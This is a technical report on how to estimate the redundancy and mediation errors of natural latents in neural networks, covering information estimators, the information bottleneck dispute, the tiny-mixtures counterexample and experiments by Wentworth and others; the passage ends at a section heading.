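Training is also random, because networks start from random weights. Suppose we fix the training data and one test photograph, train two networks from independent starting points, and take their activations on that photograph as the observables. The two runs share no randomness, so I(X1;X2) = 0 and a constant is an exact natural latent. Even if every run produced the same colour detector, it would not add to the mutual information, because it never varies.

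To measure shared learning in bits, she would also have to vary the training data from one pair of networks to the next, for example by changing the proportion of red bicycles. The data would mediate exactly between the two networks in each pair, as a coin's bias mediates between two batches of flips. Each pair would provide only one sample, so she would have to train a great many networks.

### The data's distribution or the model's

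When the randomness comes from the inputs, the errors depend on which inputs the researcher uses. If all the photographs show red bicycles, colour is constant and automatically satisfies the redundancy condition. If red bicycles always appear at dusk and blue ones at noon, an activation that responds only to brightness will get the same score as one that responds to colour.

An image generator defines its own distribution over images. A researcher who tests the conditions on images it generates learns about the generator's model of the world, while testing them on photographs teaches her about the photographs. The two distributions are never exactly the same, so the translation theorem is vulnerable to the tiny mixtures problem. According to a reply in the discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's paper, a different version of natural latents partly avoids this problem.

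A classifier has no generative model of its inputs, so it cannot be Alice or Bob, the agents in the theorem. Its activations can still serve as candidate latents. The researcher calculates an activation for each photograph and tests whether it satisfies the natural latent conditions over the patches, using the distribution of the photographs. If it passes, the theorem's guarantee applies to agents that model the patches, and the classifier has only helped the researcher find the variable. A language model is better suited to the theorem because it assigns an explicit probability to every possible text.

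### Images or text

Wentworth nevertheless prefers image generators, and has called the field's focus on language models a mistake. He wants to learn which patterns in the physical world a network represents. If a researcher finds a statistical relation between the words "human" and "dog" inside a language model, she still has to work out how it relates to actual humans and dogs, which he considers a very complicated question. From a relation between the human and dog parts of a generated picture, she can learn more directly where dogs tend to be when people are nearby.

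Some readers thought Wentworth had this backwards, because the pixels in a picture change with the camera's angle and the lighting, whereas text is compact and already uses concepts that people understand. Wentworth replied that the step from raw data to concepts is one of the main things we need to explain, and starting with text would skip it.

Another critic doubted that the kind of data matters much. Current research is on general questions, such as when networks become modular, and the critic thought the answers were probably similar for any data that reflects the structure of the world. Wentworth replied that interpretability must eventually connect a network's internals to its environment, for example to find out whether an AI system would kill people, and that this is easier with images. Readers also disagreed about whether larger language models are easier or harder to interpret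 than smaller ones.

The choice between text and images depends on the purpose of the test. Text is a good way to find out whether the method works at all, because tokens are discrete, so their entropies are finite without rounding, and the model gives exact probabilities. Wentworth's argument is stronger for interpreting a passed test. A natural latent over image patches describes what a camera recorded, while one over passages of text describes what people wrote, which is a step further from the things themselves.

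### What to exclude in each case

The table gives the meaning of a pass for each choice of observables, along with the automatic passes that a researcher should exclude.

| Observables | What passing would mean | Trivial pass to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the data | An activation captures everything that separate parts share, and each part reveals it | The input's number in a small dataset; for mediation alone, any layer that keeps the inputs distinct |
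| Units or positions in one layer | Separate blocks all encode the variable and share nothing else | Duplicate units, overlapping blocks and vectors that attention has copied; for mediation alone, the previous layer |
| Layers of one network | The variable survives from layer to layer and accounts for everything the layers share | A copy of the later layer |
| Layers of different networks | Each network encodes the variable, and their layers share nothing else | The identity of the input, or a label that both networks learned to predict |

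## Estimating the errors from samples of activations

Suppose a researcher records ten activations on each of 10,000 photographs and rounds each activation to one of four levels. The rounded values can combine in about a million ways. If the photographs spread evenly over these combinations, about 99% of them have a combination that no other photograph shares. She then labels each photograph by tossing a fair coin, and estimates the entropy of the label given the rounded activations directly from her counts. She gets about 0.005 bits, but the true value is 1 bit because the activations carry no information about the coin tosses.

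The same method that makes redundancy look perfect also makes mediation look terrible, whatever the network has learned. For two independent groups of ten activations, her counts give a mutual information of about 13.3 bits, because each combination identifies one of the 10,000 photographs and log2 10,000 is about 13.3. Conditioning on the coin toss reduces this only to 12.3 bits.

More photographs would solve this problem for ten coarsely rounded activations, but not for a layer of 512 units. For unrounded activations, even unlimited data would not give a useful answer. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues point out in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019) that the mutual information between a network's input and a continuous activation is generally infinite, because the input determines every decimal place of the activation. The mutual information between two blocks of units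 is also infinite if both determine the same continuous quantity.

### Ways to get a finite number

*Binning* divides the range of each activation into intervals and records only which interval a value falls in. This assumes that differences within an interval don't matter, but they can affect the network's output because the network computes with the unrounded values.

Adding random noise to each activation before the analysis has a similar effect, and it assumes that differences smaller than the noise don't matter. The result depends on the scale of the activations. Suppose a researcher adds noise with a variance of 1 to a unit whose activation is 10 times a standard normal input. The noisy activation carries ½ log2 101, or 3.3 bits, about the input. If she divides the unit's incoming weight by 10 and multiplies its outgoing weight by 10, a linear network computes the same function, but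 the noisy activation now carries only 0.5 bits. Dividing each activation by its standard deviation before adding noise avoids this problem.

She can also round only the latent, for example by recording whether the bicycle number is above or below its median. The redundancy error then lies between 0 and 1 bit, even if the observables are real-valued. The mediation error can still be infinite, because conditioning on a latent removes at most H(Λ) bits of dependence. If two blocks share infinitely many bits, they still do after we condition on a one-bit latent.

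Another approach is to limit the decoders. *V-information* replaces the true conditional entropy with the lowest average prediction loss achievable by any decoder in a chosen family V. If V contains only linear probes, for example, information that no linear probe can extract does not count. Limiting the decoders removes some of the automatic passes, such as those that depend on reconstructing a whole prompt from a language model's last vector.

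However, V-information does not follow all the rules of ordinary information theory. Further computation can increase V-information by making a variable easier to decode, but it never increases ordinary mutual information. The proof of the translation theorem relies on the ordinary rules, so the theorem's guarantee does not automatically hold for a latent that passes both tests for linear decoders.

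### The information bottleneck dispute

A dispute about how networks learn shows how much these choices matter. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured how much information each layer carried about the input during training. The amount rose at first and then fell, and they proposed that this later *compression* explained why trained networks work well on new data.

Their main network classified 4096 possible inputs, and its units used the function tanh, which flattens near −1 and 1. They divided each unit's range into 30 equal bins. Saxe and colleagues reproduced the result, then trained the same network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The compression disappeared from the ReLU layers.

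A single unit is enough to explain why binning affects tanh and ReLU differently. A tanh unit with a standard normal input and a weight of 1 carries about 4.9 bits when its activations are sorted into 30 bins. As the weight grows, nearly every activation ends up in the first or last bin, and the binned information falls towards 1 bit, even though the unbinned activation still determines the input exactly. A ReLU unit does not flatten out for large inputs, so its binned information keeps rising with the weight. Weights usually grow during training, so binned tanh units appear to compress.

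When Saxe and colleagues spaced the bins evenly over the input to tanh instead of its output, most layers stopped showing compression. When they binned at the computer's full precision, the information in most layers stayed at 12 bits, or log2 4096, because each of the 4096 inputs had its own activation pattern, as in the coin-toss example.

A more accurate estimator would not have settled the dispute. Saxe and colleagues also studied linear networks, where they could calculate the mutual information exactly for a given noise level, and the result still depended on the level they chose. They accept that a binned estimate could be a useful summary of a network, but it does not measure information in the unrounded activations.

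Training could appear to reduce the mediation error between two blocks of tanh units just by pushing their activations into the outer bins. Researchers should therefore repeat the natural latent test with several bin widths or noise levels. If a latent passes at only one setting, it probably passes because of that setting.

### What a good probe can certify

Redundancy is the easier condition to confirm. Suppose Λ has finitely many values and a probe q gives each of them a probability after seeing X1. The probe's *cross-entropy* is its average loss, −log2 of the probability that it gave to the correct value. It equals

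H(Λ|X1) + the average KL divergence from P[Λ|X1] to q

H(Λ|X1) is the redundancy error in its deterministic form, which the translation theorem uses. The probe's cross-entropy is an upper bound on this error, because the two differ by a KL divergence, which is never negative. A poor probe makes the bound loose, but only sampling error can make the estimate fall below the true redundancy error.

The researcher has to measure the loss on photographs that she did not use for training. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, give a standard confidence interval for this case. If the loss on a single example always lies between 0 and F, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average over N new examples is within

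F √( ln(2/δ) / 2N )

of the true cross-entropy. To limit F, she can stop the probe from ever giving a probability below 1%, which keeps the loss below 6.64 bits. With 10,000 new photographs and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.09 bits. The formula makes no assumption about the distribution of the photographs, but it requires independent samples. Several photographs of the same bicycle should therefore not be split between the training and test sets. She also has to choose the probe before looking at the test set, because the best of many probes on that set is partly the luckiest.

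But a failed probe does not refute redundancy. Pichler, Piantanida and Koliander (2020), in *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions*, construct a case in which one variable determines another but no sample of a given size reveals it. For example, if the range of an activation is divided into 100 million narrow stripes and each stripe is randomly coloured red or blue, the activation determines the colour exactly. But a sample of 1000 activations has only about a 0.5% chance of containing two from the same stripe. Without knowing the stripes in advance, nobody could distinguish the colours from coin tosses.

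Trained networks probably don't encode colours in this way. But ruling it out requires assuming something about the code, such as that nearby activations tend to have the same colour. A failed linear probe shows only that linear decoders do not work.

### Why leftover dependence can refute mediation but not confirm it

Mediation is the opposite case. If someone who knows Λ can use X1 to reliably predict even one thing about X2 that Λ does not already predict, then Λ is not an exact mediator. For example, among photographs of red bicycles, a wet road on the left might predict a wet road on the right.

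Finding no such prediction does not confirm mediation, because a rare event can create a lot of dependence. Pichler and colleagues construct two variables that are almost always independent but very rarely match to many decimal places. A sample will probably contain none of these matches, yet the mutual information grows without limit as the number of matching decimal places increases.

Computers store numbers with finite precision, which limits the effect but does not make it small. Suppose two blocks of 256 units store each activation in 32 bits, so each block holds 8192 bits. Suppose also that the blocks are independent except on three photographs in 10,000, where one block's bits are all random and the other block copies them exactly. These rare cases add about 2.5 bits of mutual information, but a test on 10,000 photographs has a 5% chance of including none of them.

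The exception is when Λ nearly determines one of the blocks, say X1. The mediation error is at most H(X1|Λ), and a good predictor of X1 from Λ gives an upper bound on that entropy. But most blocks of pixels or activations contain far more information than any single concept, so this bound is usually too large to be useful.

Assumptions can also give an upper bound. Pichler and colleagues assume that the activations lie in a known range and that their probability density never changes faster than a known rate. A simple histogram then gives a confidence interval, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of units. Two blocks of five units, with ten intervals per unit, require ten billion cells. With 10,000 samples, one error term alone is about 20 bits. Pichler and colleagues present their bound as a proof of concept and note that samples cannot verify its assumptions.

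Even refuting mediation requires an assumption when the latent is continuous. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) proves that if a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every conditionally independent continuous distribution, then it detects any given case of real dependence at most 5% of the time. No two samples have exactly the same latent value, so the researcher has to assume something about how the observables change between nearby values.

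The same paper proposes the *generalised covariance measure*, which predicts each observable from the latent and checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. This works if the predictions are accurate enough. If X1 and X2 both equal θ² plus independent noise, a straight-line prediction from θ leaves θ² in both sets of errors, so the test would reject θ even though it is a perfect mediator.

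A latent with only a few values avoids this problem. The researcher can shuffle the right halves among photographs with the same value of Λ. If mediation holds, shuffling doesn't change the distribution, so a much stronger relation between the halves in the original pairs than in the shuffled ones is valid evidence against mediation. This is a good reason to start with binary latents.

### The main estimators and their limits

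Researchers can use a confidence limit to refute a condition, but they often also want to know how large an error is. Every general-purpose estimator has some weakness on high-dimensional data.

The simplest method treats the activations as jointly normal. For two activations whose correlation given Λ is ρ, the mediation error is −½ log2(1 − ρ²). For larger blocks, the formula uses the determinants of their covariance matrices. This method needs little computation but detects only linear relations. For example, if X1 is standard normal and X2 is its square, their correlation is zero even though X1 determines X2.

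Large blocks also produce false dependence. If two normal blocks of d1 and d2 units are independent, the formula still gives about d1·d2/(2N) × 1.44 bits on average from N samples. With 10,000 photographs, this is 0.18 bits for two blocks of 50 units and nearly 5 bits for two blocks of 256. Repeating the calculation on shuffled pairs shows how much of an estimate comes from this effect.

*Nearest-neighbour* estimators infer probability density from the distance between each sample and its closest neighbours, without assuming a particular distribution. Shorter distances indicate higher density. McAllester and Stratos cite earlier work showing that the standard version needs exponentially many samples when the dependence is strong. *Kernel* estimators place a small normal distribution around each sample. If the samples are far apart compared with the width of these distributions, the version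 that Saxe and colleagues used to measure information about the input gives log2 of the number of samples, whatever the network computes.

*Variational* estimators train a function f to give high scores to real pairs (X1, X2) and low scores to shuffled pairs. The Donsker–Varadhan version gives a lower bound on the mutual information, in nats: the average of f over real pairs minus the logarithm of the average of e^f over shuffled pairs. But a few shuffled pairs with very high scores can dominate the second average, and if the sample contains none of them, the estimate can be far too high. MINE, a popular method, trains a neural network to maximise this bound. Its inventors claimed that a moderate number of samples guarantees an accurate estimate, but McAllester and Stratos found an error in the proof.

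*Contrastive* estimators train a classifier to pick the real partner of X1 from k candidates. They are more stable, but their estimates cannot exceed log2 k bits.

These limits are partly due to a general one. McAllester and Stratos prove that if a method's lower bound from N samples is valid with 99% confidence for every distribution, then with probability at least 96% that bound is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats. For 10,000 samples, this is about 34 bits.

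A sample without repeats reveals little about how many possibilities there are. Ten thousand different photographs could have come from a pool of ten billion, because the chance of drawing any photograph twice from that pool is only 0.5%. The entropy of that pool is at most 33 bits, and no variable can share more information with another than its own entropy. A method that reported 100 bits of shared information would therefore be wrong for that pool, and we cannot rule out that pool from the sample.

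This limit matters less for the mediation error than for the total dependence, I(X1;X2). A lower bound of 1 bit on the mediation error is enough to refute mediation. But two halves of a photograph may share hundreds of bits, so a researcher who wants to report the mediation error as a fraction of the total dependence may not be able to certify how large the total dependence is.

McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating mutual information as a *difference of entropies*. They train one model to predict X1 alone and another to predict X1 from X2, then subtract the second loss from the first. Each loss is an upper bound on an entropy, but the difference between them can be higher or lower than the mutual information.

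They compared several methods on pairs of 128-dimensional normal variables, with 128 samples per training step. The table gives some of their results, converted to bits.

| True mutual information | Contrastive | MINE | Donsker–Varadhan | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| 26.6 | 7.0 | 13.5 | 14.8 | 26.5 |
| 153.3 | 7.0 | 49.9 | 89.4 | 150.3 |

The contrastive method cannot give an estimate above 7 bits, which is log2 128. The difference of entropies does much better when normal models are fitted to normal data. It did about as well with logistic models, which are the wrong family for that data. McAllester and Stratos tuned every method using the true answer, which is impossible on real activations.

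On real text, the difference of entropies gave 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for sentences and their translations. For shuffled pairs, which should share no information, it gave −2.4 and −2.6 bits. An error of about 2.5 bits hardly matters when the total is 120 bits, but it would be too large for a test of mediation, which may have to distinguish 0 bits of remaining dependence from 1 bit.

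### The tiny mixtures counterexample

So far, the samples have come from the distribution of interest. A researcher might instead use samples from a learned model, such as an image generator. Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem requires two distributions to match exactly, but a generator's distribution never quite matches that of the real world.

In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a June 2024 post, Wentworth shows that approximate agreement, measured by KL divergence, is not enough. His example is a channel that carries a million random bits, where X1 is the message sent and X2 is the message received. X2 equals X1 if the channel works, and is a million random bits independent of X1 if the channel is broken.

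Alice is nearly certain that the channel works, but gives a probability of 2^−50 to its being broken. Bob is nearly certain that it is broken, and gives a probability of 2^−50 to its working. Writing P0 for the working channel and Q0 for the broken one, their distributions are

P = (1 − 2^−50) P0 + 2^−50 Q0

Q = 2^−50 P0 + (1 − 2^−50) Q0

In a typical pair under Alice's distribution, the two messages match. Alice gives such a pair a probability of about 2^−1,000,000. Bob gives it about 2^−1,000,050, nearly all of which comes from the small chance he assigns to the channel working. The ratio is 2^50, so the KL divergence from P to Q is about 50 bits. The same argument for a mismatched pair gives about 50 bits in the other direction. Both divergences are small compared with the messages, which are a million bits long.

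Under Alice's distribution, X1 is an approximate natural latent. It is an exact mediator, and X2 determines it except when the channel is broken, so the average uncertainty about X1 given X2 is 2^−50 × 1,000,000 bits, or about a billionth of a bit. Under Bob's distribution, a constant is an approximate natural latent, because it is perfectly redundant and the two messages share only about a billionth of a bit. But Alice's latent contains a million bits of information about the messages and Bob's contains none, so Alice cannot translate her latent into Bob's terms.

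In general, with messages of n bits and a small probability of 2^−m, the divergence is about m bits, each latent's error is about n/2^m bits, and the latents differ by n bits. So no theorem can bound the difference between natural latents by a fixed multiple of the divergence, even if both latents are almost perfect.

Several readers doubted that this was a defect. One argued that a small amount of evidence can reasonably change how someone divides up the world, as when a clever experiment decides between two theories of the brain. Another thought that realistic agents would keep the two hypotheses separate, with a latent for each instead of one for the mixture.

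A simple calculation supports the second reader. Let Γ be the message if X1 and X2 match, and a blank if they don't. Under both distributions, either message alone is almost always enough to work out Γ, and the messages are almost exactly independent given Γ. The total error of Γ is about 10^−13 bits, thousands of times smaller than the errors of X1 and the constant. So Alice and Bob could use the same rule to compute a latent, although Alice expects it to give a message and Bob expects a blank.

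*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* makes a similar point about the resampled latent X′. Alice's and Bob's versions of X′ still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal, but on average they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the messages. A later addition to the post proves a general bound of this kind, but it gets worse as the number of observables grows, which is another reason to use a few large blocks.

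The example means that a learned model can have a low prediction loss without having the right natural latents. An image generator's average loss exceeds the entropy of real pictures by the KL divergence from the real distribution to the model's. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3072 colour values, so an excess loss of only 0.02 bits per value gives a divergence of 61 bits per picture, which is more than the divergence between Alice and Bob. With a divergence this large, the generator's latents could be wrong, though they need not be.

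A researcher should therefore measure the errors again on real photographs, even if she found the latent using generated ones. She can also change the mixture of photographs, for example by using more taken at dusk and fewer taken at noon. *A Robust Natural Latent Over a Mixed Distribution Is Natural* proves that if a latent stays approximately natural as the weights in a mixture change, it is approximately natural over each distribution in the mixture. This check works only for conditions that appear in her data, and no realistic dataset would include an event with a probability of 2^−50.

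### A worked protocol for one feature and two halves of a photograph

The following example shows how a researcher could combine these methods. Its measurements are invented, and the confidence limits are calculated from them.

She has 60,000 photographs, each of a different bicycle. X1 is the left half of a photograph and X2 is the right half. Pixels take whole-number values, so she does not have to round the observables. The latent Λ is 1 if the bicycle number is above its median and 0 otherwise. She uses 40,000 photographs to find the median and train her models, and keeps 20,000 for testing. Λ is 1 in almost exactly half of the test photographs, so H(Λ) is 1 bit.

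To measure redundancy, she trains one probe to predict Λ from the left half and another to predict it from the right half, keeping all predicted probabilities between 1% and 99%. The probes' average test losses are 0.20 and 0.26 bits. The confidence margin is 0.064 bits, so H(Λ|X1) is at most 0.26 bits and H(Λ|X2) is at most 0.32 bits.

To measure dependence, she uses a matching game. A classifier takes one left half and 16 right halves, and assigns each right half a probability of being the left half's real partner. Assigning equal probabilities would give a loss of 4 bits. The classifier cannot gain more information about the partner's position than the two halves share, so 4 bits minus its loss is a lower bound on I(X1;X2) for any classifier.

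She divides the test set into 1250 separate groups of 16 and plays one game in each group, so the games are independent. Mixing a 1% random guess into the classifier's answers keeps its loss below 10.64 bits. Its average loss is 0.9 bits, which gives an estimate of 3.1 bits for the information the halves share. The margin of error is 0.41 bits, so they share at least 2.7 bits.

Then she plays the game again with groups in which every photograph has the same value of Λ. Knowing the feature no longer helps to find the partner, so the result is a lower bound on the mediation error. The classifier's loss is 1.4 bits, which gives an estimate of 2.6 bits and a lower limit of 2.2 bits. The table shows the results in bits, and each limit holds with 97.5% confidence.

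| Quantity | Estimate | Limit | Normalised limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty left by the left half, H(Λ\|X1) | 0.20 | at most 0.26 | at most 26% of H(Λ) |
| Uncertainty left by the right half, H(Λ\|X2) | 0.26 | at most 0.32 | at most 32% of H(Λ) |
| Shared information, I(X1;X2) | 3.1 | at least 2.7 | – |
| Mediation error, I(X1;X2\|Λ) | 2.6 | at least 2.2 | at least 63% of I(X1;X2) |

She can put a lower limit on the normalised mediation error. A one-bit feature can explain at most 1 bit of dependence, and the halves share at least 2.7 bits, so the feature explains at most 37% of what they share and at least 63% remains. She can't normalise the error by dividing 2.2 by 2.7, because both are lower limits and the true values could be much higher.

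In this example, each half reveals most of the feature, but the feature is clearly not a natural latent over the halves, and a better probe could not change this.

She should also check whether the feature does better than a constant. The two halves together determine Λ, so the formulas in *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* give the feature's total error:

total error = I(X1;X2) − H(Λ) + 2 [H(Λ|X1) + H(Λ|X2)]

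This is lower than the constant's, I(X1;X2), only if the two redundancy errors add up to less than half of H(Λ), so the comparison does not require an estimate of I(X1;X2). The probes' losses add up to 0.46 bits, just below the 0.5 bits required, but their upper limits add up to 0.59 bits. With half a million test photographs, each margin would shrink to 0.013 bits, and the same losses would be enough to show that the feature does better than a constant.

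If the second game had found no dependence, she would still need to know whether her classifier could have found any. She could add a faint matching mark to both halves of some photographs, chosen at random within each value of Λ, then retrain the classifier and repeat the game. The marks would add a known amount of dependence that the feature does not explain. If the classifier missed this added dependence, finding none in the original photographs would be very weak evidence for mediation. If the classifier detected it, she would know it can detect dependence of that kind and size, but it could still miss a relation that is rarer or harder to compute.

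## What has been tried on trained networks

Nobody seems to have published estimates of both the mediation error and the redundancy error of one latent in a trained network, like those in the bicycle example, though a small study could easily have escaped notice. Wentworth and people working with him have run several experiments on networks, and other researchers have measured how much the units of a layer repeat one another.

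### Handwritten digits

Wentworth's first experiment used a simple classifier for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. He was studying *peak breadth*, which is how far a network's weights can move before its performance suffers. The effects he measured came almost entirely from a few images that the network misclassified or barely got right, and the phenomenon he was looking for mattered little.

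This is easy to explain if the classifier used the usual cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct digit a probability of p, the loss changes with that digit's score at a rate of 1 − p. The rate is 0.0001 for a picture that the network classifies with 99.99% confidence and 0.9 for a picture where the correct digit gets only 10%, so one such mistake counts as much as 9000 confident successes. A reader suggested giving the pictures different weights. Wentworth thought this might work but had not spent much time on it before moving to a different kind of network. The natural latent errors would not have this problem, because they weight each picture by how often it occurs, but the experiment did not measure them.

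His next experiment went much better. It used small networks that generate pictures of digits from a short list of numbers. Researchers usually call this list a latent vector, but this report calls it the *code* to avoid confusion with natural latents. Wentworth computed the *Jacobian*, a table of how much each pixel changes when each number in the code changes slightly. A standard method, the singular value decomposition, splits this table into pairs of directions, one in the code and one in the picture. Each pair has a *singular value*, which measures how much the picture changes along its direction when the code changes slightly along the other.

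He took two generators trained on the same data and found codes for which they produced nearly the same picture. Roughly the same small changes to that picture were possible in both networks. He then repeated the calculation for separate chunks of one picture. The results basically matched a rough version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which predicts that distant chunks depend strongly on the same few directions in the code and that no other direction strongly affects more than one chunk.

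The prediction resembles the two natural latent conditions. The few shared directions should be recoverable from any chunk and should account for what the chunks have in common. However, singular values measure sensitivity, and converting them into bits requires choosing the noise.

For example, suppose a code has three independent standard normal numbers. The first moves both the left and right chunks with a singular value of 10. The second moves the left chunk with a value of 10 and the right chunk with a value of 0.1. The third moves the left chunk with a value of 0.1 and the right chunk with a value of 10. Each number moves a chunk along its own pixel direction. The table gives the results, in bits, after we add independent normal noise to the pixels.

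| Standard deviation of the noise | Information the chunks share | Mediation error of the first number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.85 | 0.014 |
| 0.01 | 16.1 | 6.7 |

With the larger noise, the first number explains nearly everything that the chunks share. With the smaller noise, weak effects become easy to detect, and over 40% of the dependence remains. The singular values are the same in both rows. With no noise, each chunk determines the whole code and the code determines the whole picture, so the code is an exact natural latent over the chunks regardless of what the generator has learned about digits.

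The method is also a first-order approximation around one picture, so it can miss relations that appear with larger changes. Wentworth described the work as rough heuristic testing and did not derive his predictions carefully from the theory. He also thought the work gave little information about networks' internals. The reader who had suggested new weights agreed, because two networks can respond in the same way to small changes around realistic pictures even when their internal computations are very different.

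### Twenty networks for each of two tasks

Wentworth set a related problem for a research sprint at SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Teams had to take an intuitive argument for why training might favour compressed representations and make it precise enough to test. The argument was that if a network stores its training data using fewer weights, the other weights can vary without increasing the loss. More settings of the weights then give the compressed solution, so training is more likely to find one.

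A team of three asked when two networks are doing the same thing internally. They first considered measuring the mutual information between whole networks, but a network with fixed weights is not a random variable. They estimated that defining this quantity would require training several billion networks on several trillion tasks, so they measured the mutual information between layers instead, with the input as the source of randomness.

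Both of their tasks used the 32 possible sequences of five bits. In the simple task, the network had to return the first bit. In the complex task, it had to return a fixed bit that the team had chosen at random for each sequence. The team trained 20 networks on each task. They expected that there would be many ways to do the simple task, but that the only way to do the complex one would be to memorise the table of sequences and bits. The layers of the memorising networks should therefore have been more alike.

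To get finite numbers, the team counted two activation vectors as equal if their average difference per unit was below 0.00001. This threshold is arbitrary, as bin sizes are. Unlike binning, it can also count one vector as equal to a second, and the second as equal to a third, but not the first as equal to the third.

The results were hard to interpret. Networks trained on the simple task seemed able to discard more information about the input. The least information that any two networks shared in their final layers was slightly higher for the complex task. The average may have been higher too, but the team had not checked it properly. The graphs for the complex task also looked messier, which the team thought might count against their theory.

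Even a clear difference in the expected direction would have had a simpler explanation. A network that only has to return the first bit can discard the other four immediately, while a network that has memorised a table may need all five until its last layers. Two memorising networks would then share more information because each holds more, even if they use it in different ways.

The team also computed a similarity score between two networks. For each pair of layers, one from each network, they divided the mutual information by the joint entropy, which gives 1 when each layer determines the other. They then averaged this ratio over all pairs. They noticed that a network does not always score highest against itself. For example, if a network's three layers carry 5, 5 and 1 bits about the input, it scores 0.64 against itself but 0.73 against a network that keeps all 5 bits in every layer.

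The team considered the results evidence against their theory, but probably stronger evidence against their ability to design informative experiments. They had tested a proxy for the theory using a proxy for its prediction. One member thought the similarity measure was arbitrary and pointed out that they had chosen several thresholds more or less at random, including the loss at which a network counted as trained. Another thought they should have developed the theory until it made definite predictions about very small cases. The team also tried a second approach, comparing the inputs that activate similar groups of neurons, but had only got as far as two trained networks when they ran out of time.

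This experiment is further from testing the natural latent conditions than the one on generated digits, because the team proposed no latent and measured only how much information two layers share. If both layers keep the 32 inputs distinct, the ratio is 1 even for two untrained networks.

### Editing pictures

The most ambitious attempt began in late 2023, when Wentworth and Lorell had just worked out how to handle approximation. They wanted to build an image editor that let users change a picture by changing natural latents inside a standard image generator. Other people had built similar tools, but Wentworth and Lorell hoped that natural latents would match human concepts better, so that an edit would feel like changing a thing in the picture.

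They chose the easiest and crudest option at every step. They thought this probably would not be enough, but they expected a failure to at least show them what to fix. After three to four months, the editor did not work very well, and they had learned little about why. They came to regard the project as a major mistake.

Wentworth later added that the editor had been about as successful as his earlier experiment on digits, which he had described as working quite well. But his standard had changed, because in the earlier experiment he was satisfied if anything in the picture moved in a natural way, while the editor was supposed to do things like moving one person's head. He reported no error in bits for either, so it is hard to tell whether the method had improved or worsened.

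The higher standard also required a different kind of latent. A patch of sky does not reveal where someone's head is, so the position of the head fails strong redundancy over patches of the whole picture. It could satisfy strong redundancy over parts of the head, since an eye and an ear each roughly indicate where the head is. *The Plan 2025 Update* describes the general approach as looking for components of a summary that are natural over different physical chunks of a system. In an electronic circuit, these components could be separate wires and transistors. An editor for heads would therefore have to find the right chunks in each picture before it could find the latent.

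Such an editor may fail because the variables were not natural latents, because they were natural latents that differ from the concepts people use, or because the method of changing the activations pushed the network into states it never reaches on its own. An estimate of the two errors would have distinguished the first explanation from the other two.

At the end of 2024, Wentworth and Lorell were working on a second project with an image generator. They have not reported a result from it. A reader worried that the theory was advancing while the hard part, getting good results on deep learning, was not. Wentworth replied that he was more concerned that findings about present networks might not be relevant to future ones. He gave the example of moving from a model that predicts text to a much larger one that in effect simulates a whole society of people talking. He thought studying other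 kinds of system was the only way to do work that would still matter. He and Lorell had spent several weeks in 2024 trying to apply natural latents to fluid mechanics, but this had not produced anything notable.

In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell's main focus moved away from natural latents. *The Plan 2025 Update* calls natural latents a first foothold and describes the search for the next one as wide open. One of the two directions it proposes is to train a network on images or video of real physical systems, work out how it represents them, and repeat this with other architectures and datasets to see what stays the same. Ideally, researchers would discover how networks represent structure in general without first knowing which structure to look for, and could then use networks to learn about the world. They consider this the less developed direction. Estimating the natural latent errors of a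 given activation is a much smaller task and does not depend on solving this one.

### How many units a probe needs

The best evidence on redundancy in trained networks comes from research with a different purpose. Nanda and colleagues wanted to know how much of a layer a probe needs, partly because using fewer units saves computation. They found that a random fifth of ResNet50's last hidden layer did nearly as well as the whole layer on CIFAR10. Across 30 trained networks, they measured the smallest share of randomly chosen units that reached 90% of the full layer's accuracy. The table gives this share for four convolutional networks and ViT S-16, a transformer for images.

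| Network | Units in the layer | CIFAR10 (10 classes) | CIFAR100 (100 classes) | Flowers (102 classes) | Pets (37 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 30% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 20% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| ResNet50 | 2048 | 10% | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2048 | 5% | 20% | 50% | 5% |
| VGG16 | 4096 | 5% | 20% | 20% | 5% |

Nanda and colleagues tried only a few subset sizes, with five random subsets of each size, so the percentages are approximate. Below the threshold, accuracy declines.

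This resembles the redundancy condition, with blocks of units as the observables and the class as the latent. Every share in the table except the one for flowers in ResNet50 is small enough to allow two separate blocks that each predict the class. The share for flowers in VGG16 allows five. Earlier work on two language models, which Nanda and colleagues cite, carefully selected neurons from all the layers. Random subsets are closer to the natural latent condition, because redundancy requires every block to predict the latent, including blocks that careful selection would leave out.

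An accuracy also gives an upper limit on the redundancy error, through a standard result called Fano's inequality. If a probe on block X1 is wrong at a rate of e on K classes, then

H(Λ|X1) ≤ h(e) + e · log2(K − 1)

where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. Suppose a probe on the full layer is right 90% of the time on ten equally common classes, and a probe on one block reaches nine tenths of that, or 81%. The class has 3.32 bits of entropy, and the block leaves at most 1.3 bits of uncertainty about it. This is a real limit but not a tight one, so passing the 90% mark does not establish a small redundancy error.

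The average also hides differences between classes. When Nanda and colleagues removed units, most of the drop in accuracy was in a few classes. A block might be enough to identify lorries almost perfectly but often not enough to tell cats from dogs. Reporting the uncertainty for each class would show these differences.

The redundancy depends on treating the original units as the parts of the layer. Probes on k random units did much better than probes on k random mixtures of all the units. The same class would therefore probably look less redundant if a researcher randomly rotated the layer before dividing it into blocks.

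### Could the class also be a mediator?

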